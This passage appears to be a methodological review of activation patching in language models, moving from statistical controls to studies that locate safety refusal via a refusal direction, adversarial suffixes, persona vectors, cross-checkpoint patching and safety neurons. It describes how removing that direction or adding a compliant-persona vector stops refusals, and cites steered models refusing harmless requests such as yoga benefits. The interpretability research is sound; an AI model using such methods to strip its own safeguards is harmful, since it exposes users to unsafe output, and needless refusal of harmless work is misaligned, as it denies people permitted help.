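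*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses a permutation test to guard against heads scoring high by chance. Each pair of prompts gives every head a score. The test flips the sign of all of a pair's scores with probability one half, recomputes each head's average, and records the highest average among all heads. It repeats this 5,000 times. A head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of the recorded values. Using the highest average corrects for testing many heads, but the scores of the heads that pass are still too high on average, so researchers need new prompts to estimate the size of the effect.

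Testing a patching result on new prompts only shows whether it holds across the ways those prompts differ from the original ones. Liu found that patching attention in layers 7, 10 and 11 of Pythia-1B recovered 98.4% of the gap, then tested these layers on held-out random seeds. Recovery was 95.3%, 95.3% and 104.1% in the three held-out groups that did not overlap with the search for layers. Each seed only shuffles the same eight examples, so these results suggest that the finding doesn't depend on their order, but they don't show that the same layers would matter with other examples or another task.

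Even a result that holds on new prompts may not identify a unique circuit. Few studies test every combination of layers, but Liu tested all 560 sets of three. Recovery averaged 18%, but about eight sets exceeded 80%. Layers 7, 10 and 11 came second in this test with 113.5%, behind layers 7, 8 and 11 with 125.4%. All of the top ten sets included layer 7, so the evidence for its importance is much stronger than the evidence for choosing layers 10 and 11.

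The search by heads found yet another set of components. Four heads in layers 7, 8 and 10 together recovered 87.6%, and none of the top eight heads is in layer 11. But patching all of layer 11's attention recovered 42.4% by itself. Both sets can restore much of the behaviour, so high recovery does not show which one the model relies on.

Finding a different set of components with similar recovery, after changing the search method, cut-off or random start, is a sign that the original set is not the only one that works. Researchers can search for such alternatives and claim only what the successful sets share. They can also find a test for which two sets imply different results, such as ablating the components that are in one set but not the other.

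### Random heads and shuffled donors

The study of word patterns used two negative controls. Its main experiment copied the outputs of attention heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. One group of these heads finds the abstract pattern, a second continues it, and a third retrieves the right word. The first control patched the same number of heads at the same positions, but chose them at random from the heads that had not passed the significance test.

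In Gemma 2-2B, patching the selected heads raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 16.5% to 87.5%, while patching random heads lowered it to 9%. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the selected heads raised accuracy from 59.5% to 94.5%, but patching random heads also raised it, to 66.5%, so part of the improvement may come from patching almost any heads from a prompt with more examples. Llama's accuracy with the selected heads patched is 35 points higher than with no patching and 28 points higher than with random heads patched.

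These random heads match the selected ones in number but not in depth, and the control in the study by Feldhus and colleagues has the same weakness. Excluding every significant head also makes the control easier to beat. A stricter control would use random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, with outputs that differ by a similar amount between donor and recipient. It would also use many random sets to measure how often one does as well as the selected set by chance.

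The second control, the *shuffled-token donor*, has the same rule and number of examples as the matched donor but entirely different words. Any improvement that remains cannot depend on the particular words. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* applied this control to the heads that continue the pattern. The table gives accuracy on ABA patterns with one example in the prompt.

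| Model | No patch | Matched donor | Shuffled donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, these heads seem to carry only the rule. With different words, about 69% of the improvement remains in Gemma and about 52% in Qwen, so the heads in those two models probably also carry some information about the words.

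For a format effect, the equivalent donor has the same layout but asks a different question, preferably one with a different answer. If the patch still corrects the recipient's answer, it carries information about the layout. If the model gives the donor's answer instead, the patch has copied that answer.

The same study also used donors with opposite rules. Gemma received a prompt with two words and no examples, which could continue as either ABA or ABB. Patches from an ABA donor raised the model's use of ABA from 1% to 56%, and patches from an ABB donor raised its use of ABB from 7.5% to 72.5%. General damage could push the model towards one of these answers, but not towards whichever one matched the donor's rule.

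### Two claims about format

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked which layers change when a developer adds a system prompt. They tested 17 models with 20 system prompts and compared each layer's activations with and without the prompt. They call a layer "affected" if its similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, is below 0.95. Persona instructions affected half of the layers on average in the 14 smaller models, but safety instructions affected only 7.3%. They conclude that models encode safety instructions without acting on them deeply.

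One study tested whether the affected layers cause the change in behaviour by replacing activations in the five most affected layers with those from a run without the system prompt, then doing the same for the five least affected. Each of the 17 models answered ten coding requests, and the score was the share of output lines that look like code. A model passed if the change in score was more than 0.01 larger for the most affected layers than for the least affected, and 16 models passed.

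A margin of 0.01 is tiny. If the ten replies had 20 lines each, three lines out of 200 would exceed it. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain 16 passes, because a model with no real difference would pass at most about half the time. The three largest models also passed easily, with changes above 0.42 for the affected layers and below 0.03 for the others.

The comparison is nevertheless weak because activations in the least affected layers are nearly the same with and without the system prompt, at least by this measure, so replacing them should do little. A fair control would change the most and least affected layers by the same amount. In the smallest model, only one of the 28 layers was below 0.95, so four of its five "most affected" layers did not meet the study's own definition.

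The score also can't distinguish a lost instruction from a broken model, since gibberish contains less code too. In the donor run, the model answers the same request for a Python function, so its replies should also contain plenty of code. Usama and Chang could have checked whether the share of code in the patched replies approached that in the donor replies, which is what recovery measures.

None of this tests the conclusion about safety, because the patching used coding requests and the layer comparisons used 100 general questions about facts, reasoning and writing. There is little reason to expect an instruction to refuse harmful requests to change how a model processes a harmless one. The study also reports that restrictive instructions and "You have no restrictions" change the same layers by similar amounts, with a correlation of 0.997. But the similarity score does not show the direction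 of a change, so the two instructions could push activations in opposite directions and still produce this correlation. A much better test would use harmful requests, with and without the safety instruction.

In Sandoval's study of 9.8 and 9.11, the model answered wrongly when "Q: Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" was followed by "A:", but correctly when it was followed by "Answer:". Copying only the attention part of layer 10 from the second format into the first always corrected the answer, and copying it the other way always produced the error. According to the study, any eight even-numbered heads in the layer were enough to correct the answer, seven were never enough, and odd-numbered heads never worked.

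The 1,000 trials behind the main results amount to one observation, because the model always chose the most probable token and repeating the same prompt should give the same answer. The reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% therefore does not apply to other questions. Across five pairs of numbers, the error appeared in two, and the patch corrected one of them. The paper nevertheless reports success on 80% of pairs.

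Head numbers are also arbitrary in this architecture. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads in each layer, and each group of four shares the same keys and values. Swapping two heads within a group, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged but can turn an even-numbered head into an odd-numbered one. Nothing in the architecture would therefore make training sort heads by parity. If the difference between even and odd heads is real, it must have another cause, plausibly an indexing error in the code.

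The paper contains other inconsistencies. One figure caption gives every even head a 100% success rate on its own, although the text says that fewer than eight even heads always fail. An appendix presents the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the format that works. The paper also reports testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, with 50 trials each. Processing one prompt at a time, that would take about 6.6 million runs, or more than 360 per second over the stated five hours.

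At most, the study shows that a patch to one layer changes the answer to one question in one model. A better test would use a few hundred pairs of numbers, count each pair once, and compare the even heads with random sets of eight drawn from all 32.

### Damage to nearby prompts

A patch that corrects one answer may make others worse. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure this for repairs of unsafe behaviour. The paper uses "activation patching" differently, for methods that steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, with no donor run. Its test of side effects would also work for patches that use a donor run.

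The test starts with a harmful request that a particular model has answered. It adds 19 generated variants with the same intent, such as paraphrases, translations and changes of punctuation, and ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure and five with the same key words. One score is the share of harmful prompts that the repaired model refuses, and the other is the share of harmless neighbours that it does not refuse.

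Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on 50 failures from each of four models. One method lowered Llama 8B's accuracy on the MMLU exam by only 0.07 points, but it cut the share of harmless neighbouring prompts that the model did not refuse from 97.1% to 70.8%. Testing with a general exam alone would have revealed almost none of this damage. The refusal-based scores can also understate damage, because they count any harmless prompt that the model does not refuse as preserved, even if the reply is wrong or incoherent.

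Researchers studying prompt format could use the same design. After a patch corrects the answer to one question, they could test the patch on other questions in the same layout and on the same wording in other layouts. This would show whether the patch changes how the model handles the layout or only makes one answer more likely.

### A checklist

1. Copy the recipient's own activations back into it and confirm that nothing changes.
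2. Check the alignment of the two prompts token by token, then read some full replies after the patch.
3. Select components on one set of questions and measure recovery on another. Count each distinct question once.
4. Compare the result with many random sets of components, matched in number, type and depth.
5. Use a donor with the same format but a different question, and another that should produce the opposite answer.
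6. Patch in both directions, and ablate components together as well as one at a time.
7. If the patch changes only one direction, also patch the whole component and the part of the direction that later components read.
8. Search for other sets with similar recovery, and claim only what they have in common.
9. Test nearby prompts for damage, then repeat the experiment on another model.

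## Locating refusal inside one safety-trained model

To study refusal inside one model, researchers can patch activations from a request that the model refuses into one that it answers.

### Bombs and pies

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) built on earlier patching experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta. The prompts in those experiments all began "Tell me how to make a ...". Sixteen ended with a dangerous object, such as a bomb or a gun, and sixteen with a harmless one, such as a pie or a teddy bear. The score was the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the reply.

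Patching the residual stream from dangerous requests into harmless ones had a strong effect in two expected places. In early layers, patching at the object's position in effect replaced the pie in the request with a bomb. In late layers, patching at the last token transferred an almost complete answer. Patching also worked in layers 5 to 15 at a token inside the marker that closes the user's turn, although that token is the same in every prompt. After a patch there, the model still responded about pies but treated them as dangerous, calling them harmful and illegal and declining to explain how to make one.

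Most of this effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads scored above the cut-off. Copying the outputs of all six at that token produced only a partial refusal. The model offered to help with the pie, warned that it could not supply a recipe with illegal ingredients, and then listed some kinds of pie. It refused outright only when the researchers doubled the heads' outputs, so the result is weaker evidence of what these heads usually do. The researchers also patched heads only from refused requests into accepted ones, which doesn't show that the model needs these heads to refuse.

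Keeping the wording constant rules out differences in grammar and in the kind of question, so any effect must come from the object. But the dangerous objects differ from the harmless ones in topic as well as danger. Prompts about making a water pistol or disposing of a bomb would help separate danger from the topic of weapons. The set also leaves out requests that are harmful because of their purpose, such as a request for a phishing email.

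### From a rough circuit to a direction

The researchers then used activation, attribution and path patching to look for the whole refusal circuit. They traced its rough outline but learned little about how refusal works. They therefore hypothesized instead that many kinds of harmful request produce one shared signal partway through the network, and that this signal leads to refusal whatever the topic. Researchers can test this without knowing which components produce the signal. Removing it should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

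To find the signal, Arditi and colleagues averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the residual stream for prompt $t$ at one layer and one token position. The researchers computed $r$ at every layer and at each template token after the user's message. They then used separate prompts to select the version with the strongest effects on refusal and the fewest side effects, which is called the *refusal direction*. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and were no longer matched in wording, so $r$ could also reflect differences in style or topic. The evidence that it concerns refusal comes from experiments that change it.

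Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the part of every activation that lay along the direction $r$, the models refused far less often and produced unsafe replies. Adding $r$ at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

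This is causal evidence, because the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed only the activations along one direction. They also tested on prompts they had not used to find that direction. But removing it did not always stop the model from refusing. On another set of harmful requests, Llama-2-70B with the direction removed gave harmful replies to 62.9% when it had no system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Llama-2 can therefore still refuse most harmful requests without this direction when the context supports refusal. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the wording of the system prompts only partly explains why the two models differ.

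They also leave open what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or something people have no word for.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that there is only one such direction. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to search for directions that control refusal without changing the answers to harmless requests. They found *cones* of these directions. A cone contains every positively weighted mixture of a few basis directions, so it holds infinitely many directions. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones with up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions had weak effects in cones with more dimensions.

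The basis directions of a cone are perpendicular, but they can still affect one another. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, because the network's nonlinear steps mix them. They therefore defined a stricter test, *representational independence*, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that passed, each less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once stopped more refusals, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the mean-difference direction.

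At the layer and position where researchers computed the mean difference, a direction perpendicular to it has the same average value for harmful and harmless requests. Such a direction therefore can't separate the two on average there, and the representationally independent directions should be close to this case. They might carry something that any refusal needs, such as the tone of a reply. They might also resemble the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues warned about, which a search for large effects can find even if the model does not normally use them.

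Wollschläger and colleagues looked for evidence that the model uses one of these directions by searching for suffixes that would weaken it when added to a harmful request. The suffixes did weaken it, which shows that text in the prompt can affect the direction, and the model answered 36% of the requests. But the search also rewarded compliant answers directly, so the weakened direction may not have caused them. The researchers also acknowledge that they trained all the directions to reproduce the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

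Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 categories of request, ranging from hate speech to incomplete questions and questions that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests similarly, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. However, at the reported strengths, both refusal rates were close to their maximum, so any effective direction would have produced similar rates.

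Removing the safety direction showed a clearer difference. Safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" can therefore still mean that one direction per model is enough to turn most safety refusals on or off, at least when no system prompt counteracts the change. It doesn't rule out other directions that would also work, or kinds of refusal that don't depend on this one. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof.

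### Which components write the direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, asked which components produce the refusal direction. In each of four models, they chose the layer where removing the direction stopped the most refusals. They then removed it from the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs before that layer, and dropped blocks from this set one by one as long as most of the effect remained. The last column compares the result with removing the direction from the whole residual stream at the chosen layer.

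| Model | Attention blocks kept | MLPs kept | Share of earlier components | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% |

Siu and colleagues call these sets sufficient because removing the direction from their outputs is enough to stop most refusals. This doesn't mean the sets could produce a refusal by themselves. The selection was fairly stable. Using other cut-offs changed the effect on new prompts by at most five percentage points, and a core of 8 to 12 components remained when the researchers broke ties at random. The localization is still coarse, since each attention block contains many heads.

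The excluded components also matter more than the word "sparse" suggests. Removing the direction only from them had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi (1.6% and 3.3%), but more in Mistral (17.8%) and Qwen (34.6%). Yet the selected components account for only 50% to 63% of the direction, so the excluded ones must supply the rest. Refusal may fail only when more than about half of the signal is removed. If so, the test finds enough components to push the signal below that threshold, but the components it leaves out still contribute to refusal.

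Within the selected sets, attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The sets contained more MLPs, but each contributed less, and two in Qwen contributed in the opposite direction.

Siu and colleagues also report that only about half of the residual stream's dimensions carry the refusal signal, and conclude that the direction is partly aligned with the network's own coordinates. They kept the largest 51% to 54% of the direction's coordinates, enough to make up 95% of its squared length. But a random vector with normally distributed coordinates would need about 55%, so the refusal direction is barely more concentrated than a random one. As a control, they randomly rotated the direction before keeping its largest coordinates, and removing the resulting vector no longer stopped refusals. The rotation produces an unrelated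 direction, though, and removing that would probably not stop refusals even with every coordinate included.

### How later layers use it

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied what happens after the refusal direction enters the residual stream. They patched between two runs on the same text, one of which they had steered by adding or subtracting a refusal vector at a middle layer. Because the text was identical, the tokens lined up, which avoided a problem that affects format experiments. They scored each edge between components at every generated token where the two runs favoured different words. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, about 10% of the edges recovered 85% of the steering effect.

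They also trained refusal vectors in two other ways on the two smaller models. These vectors pointed in rather different directions from the mean difference and from each other, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet their circuits shared about 90% or more of their edges, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

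This result bears on the dispute over how many refusal directions there are. Several directions can each control refusal without being separate mechanisms if they all feed the same later components. However, the three vectors came from similar data and were applied at the same layer. Running the same test on the representationally independent directions would show whether they also share a pathway.

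Steering could change an attention head's output by changing the attention weights or the *values*, the content that the head copies. To compare them, Cheng and colleagues generated full replies with steering but held one of the two at what it would have been without steering. The table gives the average loss of steering success in percentage points, because the losses that the paper calls percentages are differences between rates.

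| What the researchers held fixed or removed | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 8.83 |
| Attention values | 64.00 |
| Direct effect of the vector on the values | 47.00 |
| Direct effect of the vector on the MLPs | 45.17 |

The refusal vector thus works mainly by changing the content that attention heads copy and the input to the MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, fixing the attention weights caused a loss of up to 15 points on harmful requests, so the weights have some influence.

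An experiment by Arditi and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They took one adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests, and examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. With the suffix in place, these heads shifted their attention from the request to the suffix, and the refusal direction weakened to about the level seen on harmless requests. A random suffix of the same length left it strong. The experiment covers only one suffix and one model, and it is not a patching test. The two studies are compatible if heads must attend to the right words in the request to produce the refusal direction, but later layers can respond to it without shifting their attention. Cheng and colleagues added the direction themselves, so their experiment could not detect the earlier step.

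### Persona and refusal

How often a model refuses also depends on the persona it is given. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) reports that assigning a persona in the prompt changed refusal rates for almost all the models and datasets it covered. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for a link between persona and refusal inside the model. They computed a "compliant persona" direction from the difference between the model's activations when it was instructed to be compliant and when it was instructed to be the opposite.

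Adding this direction to Llama-3.1-8B at layer 20 lowered its refusal rate on 313 forbidden requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Of the replies, 42.2% counted as compliance and 56.2% as "degenerate", a label for incoherent or partly leaking output. When Zhong and Li then removed the persona direction at layer 20, the refusal rate rose back to 96.8%. Removing a random direction at layer 22 left it at 1.6%. The same steps had a smaller effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9% and then rose to 67.1%.

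Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts as a gate in the late layers. In their view, the model still computes that it should refuse, but a compliant persona stops it from expressing the refusal. However, they removed the direction at layer 20 immediately after adding it there, so the return to 96.8% mainly shows that reversing the intervention removes its effect. Removal at layer 18 had no effect, as one would expect, because the direction had not yet been added.

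Removing the persona direction at layer 22 is more informative, because two more layers had processed it by then. Refusals returned to 85.9% with removal at layer 22, but to only 49.8% with removal at layer 24. The effect of adding the direction was thus still mostly reversible after two layers but much less so after four. These layer positions are relative to where the direction was added, and adding it at another layer might well shift the whole pattern.

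Their other evidence comes from adding the refusal direction along with the persona vector. Llama refused only 2.6% of requests when the refusal direction was added at layer 14, before the persona vector, but 65.5% when it was added at layers 22 and 24. A late gate would produce this result, but the late addition may simply have replaced refusal signal that the persona vector had cancelled. Zhong and Li reject cancellation because the two directions have a cosine similarity of only −0.18 in Llama, far from the −1 of exact opposites. But they scaled the persona vector to three times a reference length, so it still moved the activations backwards along the refusal direction by about 0.54 of that length. In Qwen, where the similarity was −0.28, the shift was about 0.84. Whether these shifts are enough to cancel refusal depends on how strong the refusal signal was. Measuring how much of it remained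 after the persona vector was added would settle the question.

It would also help to create the persona with a system prompt and then remove the direction one layer at a time. If refusals returned, the direction would be part of how personas normally affect refusal, and the layer where removal worked best would no longer depend on where researchers had inserted a vector.

### Detecting harm, deciding to refuse and producing the words

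To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm, decide to refuse, and word the refusal. Intervening at any of these stages can change the refusal rate. Detecting harm is distinct from deciding to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence from Zhao and colleagues that harm and refusal have separable directions, and that a model may still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal.

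Most of the experiments on single models do not separate the harm signal from the decision to refuse. A patch that makes a model call a pie illegal or yoga dangerous may have changed the harm signal, or it may have changed only the decision. Safety training contains many refusals that mention danger, so a model might give this kind of explanation whenever it refuses. Researchers could test this by applying the patch while asking the model whether making a pie is harmful, yes or no. A patch to the harm signal should change the answer. A patch to the decision should still stop the model from giving the recipe but should not change the yes/no answer, unless it also makes the model decline that question.

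Common scores for refusal depend on particular words. The logit of "Sorry" minus that of "Sure" is affected both by an early component that detects danger and by a late one that only promotes apologies. Searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" can count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore also used a second model to judge whether each reply was safe, and Zhong and Li separated refusals, compliance and degenerate text.

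Some of these stages may take place after the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from the last tokens of the prompt. This is reasonable for a model that answers immediately, because its first words usually show whether it will refuse. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning at length. It may write down a possible harmless purpose, a relevant rule, or a danger that was not obvious from the request. Its decision to refuse can then depend on text that comes after the prompt.

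Researchers can test whether a reasoning model has settled on refusing by the end of the prompt by running the same prompt many times. The activations at the prompt's last token are the same in every run, apart from small numerical differences. If the model refuses in some runs and complies in others, those activations can affect the probability of refusal but do not determine what happens in each run. Researchers would then need to patch during the reasoning or at the start of the final answer. They could also keep the written reasoning fixed and change only the activations, to separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden state. Cheng and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B with its reasoning mode turned off, and Zhong and Li say their results may not apply to reasoning models.

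None of these experiments shows what safety training changed, because each compares runs of a single finished model. Training may have created the refusal direction, or it may have connected a direction already present in the base model to words of refusal. Patching the finished model could give the same results in either case.

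## Comparing checkpoints to find what safety training changed

To find out what safety training changed, researchers need to compare the finished model with an earlier checkpoint. In *cross-checkpoint patching*, they give both checkpoints the same prompt and copy activations from one into the other. If activations from a safety-trained model make its base model refuse, those activations carry something that training changed.

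### Where the method came from

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, under the name "cross-model activation patching". They wanted to know why fine-tuning Meta's Llama-7B on arithmetic made it better at an unrelated task, tracking objects in boxes. Each prompt put objects in seven labelled boxes and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of the prompts correctly, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic each completed 82%.

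They found 72 attention heads that perform this task in Llama-7B. Some find the position of the right object in the prompt, others pass it on, and a last group uses it to fetch the object. The arithmetic models still reached 72% to 73% accuracy when all heads except these 72 were mean-ablated.

Prakash and colleagues then copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B on the same prompts. Copying only the outputs of the fetching heads raised Llama-7B's performance to the level of its fine-tuned versions. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially.

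They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. Their experiment also shows that Llama-7B's later layers can use activations from a fine-tuned version. The transfer could easily have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed how the network encodes information. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) later used the same kind of patching on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on correct and corrupted versions of the sentences about John and Mary.

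But the fetching heads' outputs in the donor run also reflect any improvement in earlier heads, so the result doesn't show that training improved the fetching heads themselves. The same problem arises when researchers patch whole layers.

### What a whole-layer patch does

Suppose both checkpoints have $L$ layers. Write $D_k$ for layer $k$ of the donor and $R_k$ for layer $k$ of the recipient. Researchers replace the recipient's residual stream after layer $\ell$ with the donor's, at every token position and at every step of generation. The patched model then computes

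$$U_R \circ R_L \circ \cdots \circ R_{\ell+1} \circ D_\ell \circ \cdots \circ D_1 \circ E_D$$

reading from right to left. $E_D$ is the donor's token embedding, and $U_R$ is the recipient's final rescaling and unembedding.

This holds because layer $\ell+1$ receives only the residual stream. The recipient's first $\ell$ layers still run, but the patch overwrites their output. The result is a hybrid model made of the donor's layers up to $\ell$ and the recipient's layers after it. Copying the donor's embedding and the *weights* of its first $\ell$ layers into the recipient would give the same model. During generation, the donor must process the text the hybrid has generated so far, or the two runs will no longer match.

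If researchers patch after the last layer, the hybrid differs from the donor only in $U_R$, so it must give nearly the donor's answer, whichever layers training changed. High recovery at a late layer is therefore no evidence that the late layers matter. The *increase* in recovery from one layer to the next is informative because it measures the effect of exchanging only that next layer.

In this invented example, the score is a refusal margin, which is the logit of a refusal word minus the logit of a compliant one. The recipient is a base model with a margin of −2, and the donor is its safety-trained version with a margin of 4, so the gap is 6.

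| Patch after | Margin | Recovery | Increase since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −2 | 0% | – |
| Layer 10 | −1.5 | 8% | 8% |
| Layer 11 | 2.5 | 75% | 67% |
| Layer 12 | 2.8 | 80% | 5% |
| Donor alone | 4 | 100% | 20% |

Layer 12 has higher recovery than layer 11, but exchanging layer 12 adds only 0.3 to the margin, while exchanging layer 11 adds 4, or two thirds of the gap. The gain of 4 applies to a network with the donor's first ten layers and the recipient's layers from 12 onwards.

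In the reverse direction, the hybrid has the base model's early layers and the safety-trained model's later ones. This is a different network, so layer 11 may have a different effect in it. Suppose training made the first ten layers produce a clearer danger signal and made layer 11 turn that signal into a refusal. Patching base states into the trained model after layer 10 removes the signal, and the margin might fall from 4 to −1. Replacing layer 11 as well might lower it only to −1.4, because the trained layer 11 had little signal to act on. Layer 11 would then account for 7% of the gap instead of 67%. Both figures are correct, but each depends on the other layers in the network.

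Many studies patch only one token position, usually the last. The formula then fails in the middle layers, because later attention heads can still read the recipient's states at the other positions. An increase at layer $\ell$ may occur because the donor's layer $\ell$ has different weights, or because that layer copied in information that the donor's earlier layers computed at another position. Patching after the last layer still gives nearly the donor's next-token prediction, since no later layer moves information between positions.

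### A claim about the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 16 layers numbered from 0 to 15. The test used 80 prompts, each with a reply that human raters had preferred and one they had rejected. The score was

$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with those of the Instruct model. The score rose mainly in the middle layers, especially layer 8, and the early and late layers contributed little.

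The weak effect in the late layers is surprising. If the patch covers every position, patching after layer 15 must give the base model nearly all of the Instruct model's preference. A small effect there means either that the two models' own scores barely differ or that the patch did not replace the full state. If the scores barely differ, the hybrids patched at middle layers prefer the chosen replies more strongly than either real model does, and the Instruct model's later layers remove the excess. The peak at layer 8 would then show how an artificial mixture behaves rather than where training stored a preference.

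The size of the effect, which averaged about 160 log units at layer 9, also suggests that the patches may disrupt the model. A reply's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so a patch that makes every token less likely tends to raise the score when the rejected reply is longer. Reporting each reply's average log probability per token would show whether the preferred reply became more probable.

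Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, so pairs with a larger difference at that layer tended to gain less from patching. LASSO tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and drop the others. Distances at neighbouring layers are probably closely related, so the zero coefficients are weak evidence against those layers.

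Chaudhury reports that four principal components of the Instruct activations reproduced the full effect at layer 9, with an average of 161.6 compared with 160.3. This would suggest that the preference occupies a small part of the activation space. But the paper's text gives the variance in these components as about 15%, while a table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If the table is right, the reduced activations were almost the same as the full ones and would have reproduced nearly any effect.

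### A claim about the final layer

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, locate the change at the other end of the network. They patched the residual stream from a model with extra training to refuse harmful requests into the same model after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions had weakened its refusals. The layer numbers in the paper fit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They patched at the position where the model predicts the first token of its reply. The score was the highest logit among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest among a set of compliance tokens.

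The effect grew with depth, and patching after the final layer restored 96.9% of the gap. The final-layer patch in the reverse direction turned the safe model's positive margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

Both final-layer results would have occurred regardless of where fine-tuning changed the model. After the last layer, the patched model has the donor's complete state at that position and only has to convert it into logits. The missing 3.1% comes from differences in the final rescaling and unembedding. A large increase between the last two layers would be better evidence, but it could still come partly from information that the final layer's attention heads copied from earlier positions.

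Guo and colleagues also estimated *sharpness*, roughly how strongly a small change to a block of weights would alter the probability of a refusal. After training on the 100 examples, sharpness in the last MLP's output matrix had risen 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with about 1.2-fold for correct answers in a model trained on science questions. This shows that refusal became more sensitive to further changes in those weights, but not that the changes already made there caused the loss of refusals.

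They also used the logit lens to measure the logits of refusal and compliance tokens at each layer. In the weakened model, the refusal logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logits rose earlier than in the safe model and ended higher. This supports their view that fine-tuning left the refusal signal in place and strengthened something that competes with it. But if fine-tuning raises the compliance logits before the final layer, the cause probably lies at least partly in earlier layers.

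A direct test would copy only the final layer's weights from the safe model into the weakened one. If the final layer is the main cause, most refusals should return. If they don't, researchers could copy progressively larger blocks of late layers until they do.

### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched at the level of individual neurons rather than whole layers. A *neuron* here is one number in the wide hidden layer of an MLP. They started from base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, fine-tuned each on conversations, and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make harmless replies more probable.

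To find candidate neurons, they ran the conversation-tuned model and the DPO model on the same text and gave each neuron $i$ a *change score*:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_{i,t}^{\text{tuned}} - a_{i,t}^{\text{DPO}}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ of a reply, and $T$ is the number of reply tokens across all prompts. The score measures only how much the activations differ, so the researchers used patching to test whether those differences affect safety.

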